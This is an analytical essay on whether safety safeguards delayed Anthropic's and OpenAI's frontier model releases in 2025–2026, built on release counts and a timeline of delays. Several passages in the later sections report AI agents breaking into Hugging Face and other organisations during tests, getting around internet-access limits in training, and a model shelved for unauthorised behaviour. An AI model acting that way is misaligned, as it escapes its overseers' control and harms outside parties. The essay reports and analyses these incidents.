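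To do better, she has to apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program. If Anthropic accepts her, she can send the same list to Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with biology safeguards designed for professional research. The price per token is the same, the cybersecurity restrictions stay on, and Anthropic normally keeps her data for 30 days. If Anthropic turns her down, she is left with Opus 5. The classifier would treat the virologist's list the same way if the student sent it, but the student would be much less likely to be verified.

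### Did the restrictions bring the release forward, or just move the cost?

Anthropic says that blocking biology requests let other users have Fable 5 sooner. In August it wrote that holding the model back until the safeguards were much better would have delayed general access "by weeks or months". This is the company's own estimate of a delay that didn't happen, but the dates make it plausible. Anthropic announced the narrower classifier 59 days after launching Fable 5. If it had waited for that classifier before launching, and the work had taken as long, the launch would have slipped by about two months. The work might have gone faster with a launch waiting, or more slowly without feedback from real users.

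The estimate compares using a broad block with waiting for a precise one. A third option was to release Fable 5 with the narrow biology classifiers that earlier models had, without a delay or a broad block. The restrictions brought the release forward only if that option was too dangerous.

Anthropic argues that it was, because its tests found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user "significant uplift", meaning help that person could not find elsewhere. The fallback then reduces the risk to the extent that Opus is less useful to an attacker than Fable. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, the fallback at launch, lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. The argument is sensible, but it relies on test results and doesn't show that any attacker achieved less.

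A critic could fairly reply that the safeguards clearly hinder researchers, while their benefit is mostly assumed. The closest thing to evidence from real use came in September 2026, when Anthropic said it had blocked bad actors trying to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons, according to *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story in Deccan Chronicle. *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters story in Business Standard, notes that the biological findings met some scepticism.

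If the report is right, people do try to use Claude for dangerous biology and Anthropic catches at least some of them, which makes the threat less hypothetical. But we can't tell from a record of blocked attempts how many others went unnoticed, or whether the people Anthropic stopped moved to another company's model. The record also doesn't separate the effect of Fable's broad block from that of the narrow classifiers and account bans Anthropic already had. To judge the broad block, we would need to know how much further a capable attacker gets with an unrestricted Fable than with Opus 5.

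The loosening since June weakens the case that the original block was necessary for safety. If Anthropic is right that the safeguards remained robust, most of the blocks at launch stopped harmless biology questions and prevented very little misuse, because the classifier was not yet precise. Anthropic still restricts virology and molecular design because useful and dangerous work look alike in those fields, so better classifiers alone may not be enough to remove these restrictions.

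## Would models have been released sooner without the safeguards?

Some models might have come out days or weeks sooner without the biological safeguards, but no published date suggests that either company held a finished model for months because of them. The effect can't be measured exactly because nobody can observe when Anthropic and OpenAI would have released their models without the safeguards.

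Safeguards can delay releases even when releases are speeding up. Suppose better tools and stiffer competition would have led a company to cut the wait between models from 120 days to 45, but it moved some researchers onto classifiers and the wait fell only to 55. It would be releasing models more than twice as often as before, yet the safeguards would have delayed each one by ten days. OpenAI did intend to speed up around the time it adopted High treatment. Soon after GPT-5 came out, it wanted to release GPT-6 in less than the two and a half years it had taken to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shifts focus to GPT-6*. We don't know how much faster OpenAI would have released models without the safeguards.

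Two imperfect substitutes for knowing when the models would have been released without the safeguards are other developers' releases over the same months and the dates by which particular models already existed.

### Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

The ideal comparison would be a company just like Anthropic or OpenAI that put no biological safeguards on its models, but none of the obvious candidates fits. Google adopted safeguards the same summer. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model was dangerous. The same month, xAI described its filters against biological and chemical weapons requests.

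Meta published a policy covering biological weapons in February 2025, but anyone could download its Llama 4 models, released that April, and run them without a separate filter. Meta kept its next major model, Muse Spark, on its own servers, where it could screen requests. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, said on 8 April 2026 that Muse Spark made Meta competitive again.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, comes closest to a company without the safeguards, because it still lets people download its models. It also differs from Anthropic and OpenAI in its funding, access to chips and the rules it works under. DeepSeek took about sixteen months to go from V3 to V4, longer than OpenAI took from GPT-5 to GPT-6, so companies without heavy biological safeguards can also have long gaps between major versions.

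Models with the safeguards did not obviously arrive late. *The April 2026 frontier-model wave* (alckasoc, 2026) lists eight new flagships released between 12 and 30 April 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on the 16th and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on the 23rd, both with heightened biological safeguards. DeepSeek V4 followed on the 24th and xAI's Grok 4.3 on the 30th. Artificial Analysis called GPT-5.5 the new leading model on the day it came out. OpenAI might have launched it earlier without treating it as High capability, but no rival had overtaken it by the time it was released.

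Figures from the following autumn are no clearer. LM Market Cap's *Model Release Velocity* compares each developer's release rate over the previous 90 days with its overall average. OpenAI was releasing models at 2.8 times its average rate, DeepSeek at 2.4 times and Anthropic at 1.3 times, while xAI and Meta had slowed down. Of the two companies with the longest record of biological designations, OpenAI had therefore sped up more than DeepSeek and Anthropic less. These figures include small and specialised models, so they are weak evidence about flagship releases.

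### A before-and-after comparison

SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counts five companies' major models from the start of 2023 to June 2026 and gives a separate figure for the last four quarters, which allows a simple before-and-after comparison. Those four quarters began in July 2025, about six weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4 and just before OpenAI first treated a model as High. Subtracting their figure from the total gives the count for the previous two and a half years.

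| Company | Releases a year, 2023 to mid-2025 | Releases, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.8 | 6 | +3.2 |
| OpenAI | 2.4 | 5 | +2.6 |
| Google | 1.6 | 4 | +2.4 |
| DeepSeek | 1.2 | 2 | +0.8 |
| Meta | 2.8 | 1 | −1.8 |

SwiftAlerts gives Meta no releases in the last year because it overlooks Muse Spark, which the table includes. xAI is not in the count.

The difference-in-differences method subtracts the change at companies that did not adopt a measure from the change at companies that did. This should remove the effect of anything that affected the whole industry, such as better chips. Anthropic and OpenAI gained an average of 2.9 releases a year, and the other three companies gained an average of 0.5, which would mean that the safeguards added 2.4 releases a year. There is no good reason to believe that, and the result does not hold under small changes to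 the analysis.

Meta's quiet year accounts for much of the gap. With Google as the only comparison, the 2.4 extra releases fall to 0.5. Comparing proportional growth reverses the result, because Anthropic and OpenAI slightly more than doubled their release rates while Google's grew by a factor of 2.5. On this measure, whether the safeguards appear to have slowed releases or sped them up depends on one Google model. If Google had released three major models instead of four, its rate would have grown by a factor of 1.9, less than Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

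Chance is also hard to rule out with only five companies. They form ten possible pairs, so a pair picked at random would have the two largest increases one time in ten. Researchers usually treat a result as more than luck only if it would occur by chance at most one time in twenty, and no ranking of these five companies could meet that standard.

More releases would not fix the other problems. Google had safeguards of its own for most of the later period, so treating it as unaffected would hide any delay that all three companies shared. The method also assumes that one company's safeguards don't affect when another company releases its models, and in AI they easily could. According to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report, Ahmed Abbasi, a professor at Notre Dame's business school, did not think it was a coincidence that several developers announced updates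 in the same week of September 2026. Noah Faro, who leads technology at an AI finance start-up, said that companies can guess what their rivals are planning from how much cloud computing is available. If Anthropic delayed a model, Google might take longer too, and the comparison would miss the delay at both companies.

### What filled the time before release

Release lag is closer to what we want to know, and for a few models there are dates that put limits on it.

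| Model | Evidence that it existed | Public release | Gap | What is known about the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 ("Orion") | Press reports, November 2024 | 27 February 2025 | over three months | Disappointing results |
| Claude Opus 4 | Training data to March 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 82 days at most | Training, testing and ASL-3 work |
| GPT-5 thinking | Test version apparently from 13 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | at least 25 days | Several kinds of testing |
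| Claude Mythos Preview | Limited access from April 2026 | None; Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 | 40 to 69 days to Fable 5 | Mainly cybersecurity |
| GPT-5.6 | Limited preview | 9 July 2026 | unclear | A government request |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | In SecureBio's hands on 26 October 2026 | 17 November 2026 | at least 22 days | Biology and other testing |

The first wait in the table came before either company made a designation. Futurism's *The AGI bubble is bursting a little bit* cites a Bloomberg report that Orion was performing well below OpenAI's hopes and that the timing of Claude 3.5 Opus was uncertain. OpenAI eventually released Orion as GPT-4.5. Companies were already holding back models they didn't think were good enough, so a long wait after 2025 does not by itself indicate safeguard work.

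Cybersecurity is the main explanation for Mythos Preview's limited release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced the model could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and that selected partners used it to find and fix bugs. Fable 5 is better evidence on whether biological safeguards delayed releases, because Anthropic launched it without waiting for a more precise biology classifier.

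Government involvement is a more likely cause of GPT-5.6's delay than biological safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) mentions a government request and says the power of the newest models had the Trump administration rethinking its hands-off approach. The newsletter codingwithroby also links the general release to government involvement. It dates Fable 5's return to 1 July, after a 19-day government suspension. The suspension was a withdrawal, not a delayed release, but it left ordinary customers without the model for nearly as long as the whole known gap before GPT-6.2.

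GPT-6.2 is the clearest case of biology work taking up the time before a launch, but cancelling SecureBio's 18 days of testing might not have brought the launch forward by 18 days, because cybersecurity tests may have been running at the same time. OpenAI has not published the dates of those tests. If they began at the same time as the biology tests and took 17 days, dropping the biology tests would have saved one day. If they took five, it could have saved 13.

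Claude Opus 5.5 uses safeguards like Fable's, including the biology fallback to Claude Opus 5, according to Last Week in AI (2026). Anthropic released it 21 days after Fable 5.1. If the safeguards had taken months to rebuild for each model, Anthropic could not have kept to that schedule unless it had worked on both models in parallel.

Other statements about unreleased work are too vague to help. Gian Segato of Anthropic said in a talk that the company had developed most flagship features months before users got them, according to ShiftMag's *Gian Segato, Anthropic*. But a feature can be ready long after the model it depends on, or wait for reasons unrelated to safety. The best clue to when GPT-6 Astra was trained is Altman's remark in March 2026 about a model then training in Texas. *GPT 6* offers only a guess that this model was Astra.

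### Why published counts of release speed disagree

Several writers have counted how often AI companies release models, and their results range from a sharp acceleration to no recent change. Segreto's *The Release Clock* counts 67 flagship models from seven developers between March 2023 and July 2026. Sullivan (2026), in a Fast Company article that Asharq Al-Awsat republished in Arabic, compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's releases in the two halves of 2026. 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) counts the two companies' major models together. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* covers 223 models from ten developers, and Tunguz's *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (2026) uses Artificial Analysis' catalogue of models from major developers.

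| Count | Periods compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Segreto, Anthropic | 2024, 2025, early 2026 | one every 116, 55, 29 days |
| Segreto, OpenAI | 2024, 2025, early 2026 | one every 103, 52, 35 days |
| Sullivan, Anthropic | first half of 2026, second half so far | one every 46, 26 days |
| Sullivan, OpenAI | first half of 2026, second half so far | one every 46, 51 days |
| 新智元, both companies together | 2023, 2026 | one every 73, 18 days |
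| Keenable, ten developers together | over two years | one every 17, 4 days |
| Tunguz, major developers together | November 2025 to August 2026 | about 20 a month, no trend |

Counting several companies' releases together shortens the interval between releases even when no company speeds up. Two companies that each release a model every 60 days together average one every 30 days, and four average one every 15. Segreto's industry-wide interval fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 in the first half of 2026, and he attributes much of this to new competitors. Only the separate figures for each company can help show whether ASL-3 or High treatment slowed its releases.

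Another large disagreement comes from which models are counted. For Anthropic in the first half of 2026, Segreto's interval is 29 days and Sullivan's is 46, which implies about six models for Segreto and four for Sullivan. Segreto probably includes a couple that Sullivan leaves out, perhaps from the cheaper Sonnet line.

Sullivan's figure for OpenAI depends on very few releases, although it looks like the slowdown a critic of the safeguards might expect. Averaging the 77 days before GPT-5.6, the 56 before GPT-6 Astra and the 19 before GPT-6 Sol gives the same 51 days. Most of the 77-day wait fell in the first half of the year. Leaving out the cheaper GPT-6 Sol raises the average to 66.5 days. High treatment was in force throughout 2026, so neither average compares OpenAI with and without it.

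Google's releases show how a counting rule can change the direction of a trend. Segreto describes Google as releasing models quickly in 2025 and more slowly in 2026, while SwiftAlerts describes it as nearly flat through 2025 and then speeding up sharply in the second quarter of 2026. SwiftAlerts says it excludes point releases, the smaller upgrades, which Segreto seems to count. If Google shipped many upgrades in 2025 and more new versions in 2026, both descriptions could be right. However, SwiftAlerts doesn't apply its rule consistently, since it includes the point releases GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

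Counting only the most important models is also inconclusive, because writers disagree about which models those are. Sullivan found that the intervals between wholly new flagships at Anthropic and OpenAI barely changed during 2026. Keenable reports that the average interval between the last five models to take the lead on a benchmark fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026. Tunguz counts jumps of at least three points on Artificial Analysis' index and finds one about every three and a half months.

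GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capability index for about a year. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in early 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median leader has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Globaia's chart of Epoch's data shows Claude Fable 5.2 in the lead by November 2026. Heightened safeguards did not keep Anthropic from taking the lead, but short leads also depend on how many companies are close together, so they don't show how quickly Anthropic would have released its models without the safeguards.

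### What else could have sped up releases

According to IT之家, Altman told CNBC on 3 September 2026 that all the labs were iterating faster, partly because everyone was back from the summer holidays. He was launching GPT-6 Astra that day and had an interest in making the industry sound fast. But if he was roughly right, something common to all the labs was shortening the time between releases, which could have hidden a moderate delay from biological safeguards.

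Smaller upgrades are the best-supported explanation, since they account for most of Anthropic's extra flagships. Companies can upgrade an existing model by giving it more training, a longer memory for the current task or more time to reason. They don't have to repeat the initial training, which is the slowest part. In Fast Company Middle East, the AI researcher Longpre compares the results to "patches to regular software" and says that variants come out every one or two weeks. Segreto points out that once a company has moved from rare big launches to frequent small ones, it needs some other improvement to go faster again.

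A change in training methods helped make those upgrades worthwhile. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures of AI ability showed progress speeding up, apparently with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. On those measures, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. The gains were in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and training can reward correct ones. OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model, eight months before Anthropic activated ASL-3, so the pace was likely to pick up in 2025 with or without biological safeguards. Epoch AI warns that more frequent releases can make progress appear to speed up when it hasn't, but found that its conclusion held after correcting for this.

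Competition gave the companies a strong reason to release models without delay. In March 2026 the top models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of each other on a leaderboard where people choose between two anonymous answers, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A 25-point lead on the usual chess-style rating scale means winning about 54% of the time. Leads were small and the median stay at the top was seven weeks, so a company that held back its best model for three weeks could lose nearly half its time in first place.

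Segreto thinks a developer that slows down loses revenue within a quarter. Tunguz's figures cast some doubt on this. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, about 84% of usage goes to models that are not state of the art. These figures exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, who may care more about having the best model. The figures are consistent with developers also competing on price, which helps explain why both companies released cheaper models in September 2026. Arnal Dayaratna of the research firm IDC told Sullivan that any speed-up came from a better understanding of market demand and from pressure from open-source developers.

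AI-written code probably contributed too, more to the releases of 2026 than to those of 2025. Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies how people use AI, suggested that companies whose models help build the next ones would release faster than their rivals, and that this was happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI. SwiftAlerts found that pattern in its data but called release speed "a proxy, not proof", because more money or better management would also lead to faster releases.

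The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026, 12% in May and 26% in August, according to 新智元. Yet Anthropic had already cut the interval between flagship models to under two months in the autumn of 2025. AI could still have sped up coding by then, because engineers can get a lot of help from a model before it leads any work. At OpenAI, AI agents worked fewer hours than people until June 2026 and about three times as many by mid-August, but by Sullivan's count, the company's releases came slightly further apart in that half of the year. The benefits of the agents' work may take months to reach a finished model.

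Both companies were also preparing to go public, each with a private valuation near a trillion dollars. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had privately questioned whether the company could pay for future computing contracts if revenue didn't grow faster. Analysts Sullivan consulted linked the companies' finances to their release dates. Arun Chandrasekaran of Gartner said that labs time releases to keep market share, win business customers or shape investors' expectations. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook said the companies had to show investors that their spending produced a repeatable process rather than a one-time success.

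Frequent launches are one way to show that. They also give management a reason to start safeguard work early, put more people on it or accept a classifier that blocks too much, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The safeguards could then cost a company money, take up researchers' time and frustrate some customers without changing the launch date.

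## What did delay frontier models in 2026?

Government orders, AI agents that acted without permission, and fears about hacking delayed frontier models in 2026. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave biology as the main reason for any of these delays, though biological safeguards may have contributed to two of them. OpenAI held GPT-6 Astra for some weeks because it had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. This was the only delay that clearly followed from a formal designation.

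### The delays in order

| When (2026) | What the company held back | For how long | Trigger | Did a formal designation cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | General sale of Claude Mythos | about four months | Skill at finding software flaws | no |
| 12 June to 1 July | Claude Fable 5, already on sale | 19 days | US export-control directive | no |
| Before 9 July | GPT-5.6, except for selected partners | unclear | Government request | none reported |
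| August | Part of OpenAI's training | two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Hugging Face breach | no |
| August to 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | some weeks | Unfinished cybersecurity safeguards | **yes, Critical** |
| From late August | Anthropic's riskier training environments | several weeks | Security incidents | no |
| From late September | OpenAI's work on its most capable models | unclear | Agents getting around restrictions | no |
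| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra | never went on sale | Unauthorised behaviour | no |
| Autumn | General release of new frontier models at Anthropic | open-ended | Misuse classifiers not good enough | none reported |
| Autumn | Full internal use of one Anthropic model | not stated | Unfinished testing and monitoring | none reported |
| November to January 2027 | Initial training of Anthropic's next model | at least six weeks | Higher standard for security and alignment | none reported |

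If a company holds back a finished model, customers get that model later. A company that pauses training can keep selling and upgrading its existing models, and customers notice the delay only months later, when the next model would have been ready.

### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's longest known delay of the year began well before the summer's security incidents. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in October that the company had held Mythos back for four months. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, dates the delay to February to June and quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic likely gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

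The safeguards probably didn't account for the whole four-month hold. Some of that time would have gone to ordinary testing, and selected partners had access to Mythos Preview from April so they could find and fix software flaws. Still, the hold was much longer than any delay visible in the first year of ASL-3.

As far as the public record shows, no designation required Anthropic to delay Mythos Preview. Anthropic's hub lists the model's formal level as CB-1, and Anthropic already had the protections for that level.

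Biological safeguards may also have delayed Fable 5, which launched on 9 June with a broad biology block. The block delayed the launch only if Anthropic finished it after everything else, including the cybersecurity classifiers, and then only by the extra time it took. Anthropic hasn't published the dates that would show whether this happened. A long delay is less likely because Anthropic chose a crude block over a precise one so that it could launch sooner.

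The US export-control directive caused the suspension of Fable 5. It is less clear what prompted the directive, and concern about biology somewhere in the government may have played a part. But Anthropic had already launched the model with its safeguards running, so the suspension can't have been to give the company time to finish them. Unfinished safeguards can't explain the limited preview of GPT-5.6 either, which Axios linked to a government request, because OpenAI was already treating its models as High in both biology and cybersecurity by then.

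### OpenAI's August pause and GPT-6 Astra

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. OpenAI responded by slowing its training, and announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. According to *Path to Astra*, the pause covered two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release, and OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

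GPT-6 Astra played no part in the breach, but OpenAI delayed it too. Yicai's *Anthropic发新模型，OpenAI同日预告新品将安全优先* (2026) reports that OpenAI put off parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks to strengthen and test its protections. Some were meant to stop people from using the model for hacking, and others to stop it from taking unauthorised actions.

Astra was the first model OpenAI designated Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI says a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across several protected systems without a person directing each step. The designation calls for stricter safeguards during development as well as before release. An unfinished safeguard can therefore delay training and internal use, whereas the biological safeguards of 2025 mainly had to be ready by launch.

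OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably, added protections against misuse and monitored the model for unauthorised activity. The first two measures resemble its biology safeguards from a year earlier, but unlike those, the cybersecurity safeguards still needed work in August 2026.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that Astra had been waiting. Yicai paraphrased him as saying that OpenAI had finished training Astra some time before, and had slowed later models as needed to leave enough room for work on safety and alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. So the safeguards delayed both a finished model and the ones after it. Altman had an obvious interest in stressing safety six weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach, but it is slightly awkward for a chief executive to volunteer that a finished product went unsold,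 and his statement agrees with the company's own account.

Astra's delay is harder to measure. Reuters reported on 7 August, in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level and had paused internal work that didn't meet its strengthened controls. The rollout began on 3 September. If OpenAI had finished training Astra by 7 August, the release lag was at least 27 days, but ordinary testing would have taken up part of that time anyway.

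OpenAI made the formal designation on 1 September, two days before the rollout, but it had already been treating the model as possibly Critical for weeks. Measuring from the designation would therefore understate the delay.

The delay isn't visible in the release intervals either, because Astra still followed the previous flagship sooner than OpenAI's models usually do. A week or two of biology work on other models could also have gone unnoticed in those intervals.

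Even then, OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. Anthropic had similarly restricted Fable 5's biology functions in June. These restrictions let both companies start selling the rest of the model earlier.

Anthropic paused some training of its own in late August, after its models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that the company had stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The head of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, told Yicai that the break-ins had probably forced Anthropic to act. The pause didn't delay Fable 5.1, which had already finished training and came out the day after the announcement.

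### The second OpenAI pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped much more of its work in late September, when it said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the pause to 20 September, when an agent got around limits on its internet access during training. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead links it to earlier incidents.

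SecureBio was testing GPT-6.2 by 26 October, about a month after the announcement, so OpenAI had probably resumed some of the paused work by then. The pause may also never have covered that model.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), but the model never reached the public. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the halt to 28 September and attributes it to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's greater capability against unauthorised behaviour.

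The problem seems to have been specific to this model. OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra in October. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a better Astra than they would have under the October plan. The delay was comparable to the one before GPT-6 Astra, and biology had no known part in it. Safeguards against dangerous users couldn't have prevented it either, because the problem was what the model did on its own.

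### Anthropic's postponed training run

On 30 November, Amodei announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes Amodei as saying that no incident caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress by January.

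Anthropic is using the time to improve alignment and better protect its model weights. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes tightly restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models and more than 18,000 security issues the company found and fixed in its internal systems. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is now moving over 100 more. It is also checking its training data and practice tasks, and new algorithms must pass a safety review before going into a training run.

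The pause is partial. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller internal research projects continue. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei expects this research to make up for some, but far from all, of the lost time.

Amodei calls six weeks substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR estimated, according to ABC News, that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks may now bring about as much progress as twelve weeks did then. But six weeks is short compared with the 383 days Anthropic took to get from Opus 4 to Fable 5. If its next generation took as long, a six-week delay would move the release from late June to early August 2027 and lengthen the wait by 11%.

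Anthropic is also trying out a shorter wait of 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Security and alignment researchers can still use the model once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use. The rule doesn't stop Anthropic from releasing the model, so it could slow the next one without affecting the current launch.

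### Did Anthropic pause releases too?

News reports differed on what Anthropic had delayed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, opens by saying the company had paused the release of its latest model, and describes the six weeks as part of that pause. The Associated Press story reports only the pretraining delay. A CNN story on Scripps News and Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* report both a pretraining delay and a separate pause on general releases.

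Amodei's words support the reading that these were separate decisions. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei writes that Anthropic's approach had led it to accept "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment". As examples, he says that the company recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which pushed back some launches, and that it limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls. The six-week figure applies to pretraining, and the pause on releases has no stated length.

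The release pause seems to conflict with Anthropic's recent launches, and Scripps News points out that the company had kept updating its Mythos and Fable models. The pause may cover only models more capable than Fable 5.2, or it may have begun after Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November. The essay appeared 21 days after that launch, so even a complete stop since then would not yet have produced an unusually long gap between releases.

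This is the year's most interesting delay for biology because biological screening may have contributed to it. Anthropic found that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", and the classifiers on its top models screen for biology and chemistry as well as hacking. In that passage, Anthropic doesn't specify which subject fell short. Cybersecurity is more likely, given the rest of the year. But if biological screening was holding back an Anthropic model at the end of November, the company's most mature safeguards had become a cause of delay after 18 months in use.

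### How much to believe

Outsiders can't check most of these delays. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the run begin. Anthropic also decides for itself when its safety work is good enough.

The same post provides some evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic stated in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had recently delayed pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". A false statement there would carry legal risk, as the author concedes. The filing date also shows that Anthropic had decided on the delay at least five weeks before it became news.

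Amodei had reasons to publicise the delay. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day the essay came out, according to ABC News. Index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close, so the rise isn't good evidence of what investors thought about the delay, though they at least didn't treat it as a disaster.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, responds to Amodei's wider claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a choice in ways that outsiders can't easily see. Any of these could apply to a delay that followed months of public pressure over runaway agents, even if no single incident set it off.

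Nothing published in the first days of December changed the length or terms of the delay. UA.News reported on 3 December that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had responded to Amodei within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI should surpass humans. The proposal concerned future systems and did not delay any model then being prepared for release.

### Do missing safeguards explain the delays?

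One possible explanation for the contrast with biology is that a designation delays a model when the safeguards it requires don't exist yet, but not when they are already running. This fits some cases well but doesn't cover others.

| Case | Formal designation | Safeguards when the model was nearly ready | Known delay | Does the explanation fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most launches after Opus 4 and GPT-5 | ASL-3, CB-1 or High | already running | none visible | yes |
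| Claude Opus 4 | first ASL-3 | finished around launch | a few weeks at most | partly |
| GPT-6 Astra | first Critical | unfinished | some weeks | yes |
| Claude Mythos | CB-1 | biology protections running, others unfinished | about four months | no designation caused it |
| Fable 5 suspension, GPT-5.6 preview | CB-1; High | already running | 19 days; unclear | no, the government stepped in |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | not stated | did not fix the model's behaviour | never went on sale | no |
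| Anthropic's autumn delays | none reported | below a new, higher standard | six weeks or more | no designation caused them |

GPT-6 Astra is the best example of a risk designation delaying a release. It was OpenAI's first Critical model, the designation required new protections, and the company says it spent the extra weeks on them. But OpenAI was also recovering from the Hugging Face breach and might have held back a strong new hacking model under any policy, so we can't attribute the whole delay to the designation.

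The routine biological launches also fit this explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI kept applying biological-risk designations to new models and releasing them quickly, with most of the safeguards carried over from earlier launches. This support is weaker than it looks, because the Astra case shows that a delay of several weeks can go unnoticed in the release intervals.

Claude Opus 4's safeguards were as new as Astra's, yet its launch shows no sign of a long delay, probably because Anthropic had started the work early. Delay therefore depends on whether the safeguards are ready when the model is. If a company expects a designation, meeting its requirements may not delay the release at all, even if the company has to build everything from scratch.

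The explanation is least accurate about the role of formal designations. In most of the eleven delays in the first table, the company thought its protections were inadequate in some way, but a formal designation caused only one. Anthropic held Mythos for four months, and later its next training run, though no reported designation required it to. Missing safeguards often cause delays, but companies have mostly used their own judgment in deciding to delay.

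Anthropic delayed models in the autumn to improve its classifiers and weight security. Both had been running since May 2025, but the company decided that neither was good enough for its next models. If we count safeguards as "missing" whenever a company delays a model to improve them, no case could disprove the explanation that missing safeguards cause delays. We can test that explanation only where the required standard was public before the delay, as it was in few of the 2026 cases.

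Companies can also avoid a delay by releasing a model before the safeguard they want is finished. Anthropic narrowed its security standard just before launching Opus 4, and it settled for a broad biology block on Fable 5. That block was acceptable because most customers rarely ask about viruses. OpenAI could restrict Astra's hacking functions for a similar reason. It had no such option for GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model that ignores its instructions is a problem for every customer.

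I think when the problems arose explains more of the difference between biology and the delays of 2026 than the age of the safeguards does. The biological classifiers filter what users ask a finished model. Several of the 2026 failures happened before release, when agents in training or testing did things nobody had asked them to do, and filtering customers' questions doesn't prevent that. The companies had to change how they trained and contained the models, which delayed training runs as well as launches.

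A new biological designation at the next level up would test this explanation better. OpenAI has never designated a model Critical in biology. The explanation predicts that doing so would delay the release unless OpenAI had prepared well in advance. It predicts a shorter delay if an Anthropic model crossed CB-2, because Anthropic would mainly need to extend existing protections to more kinds of request.

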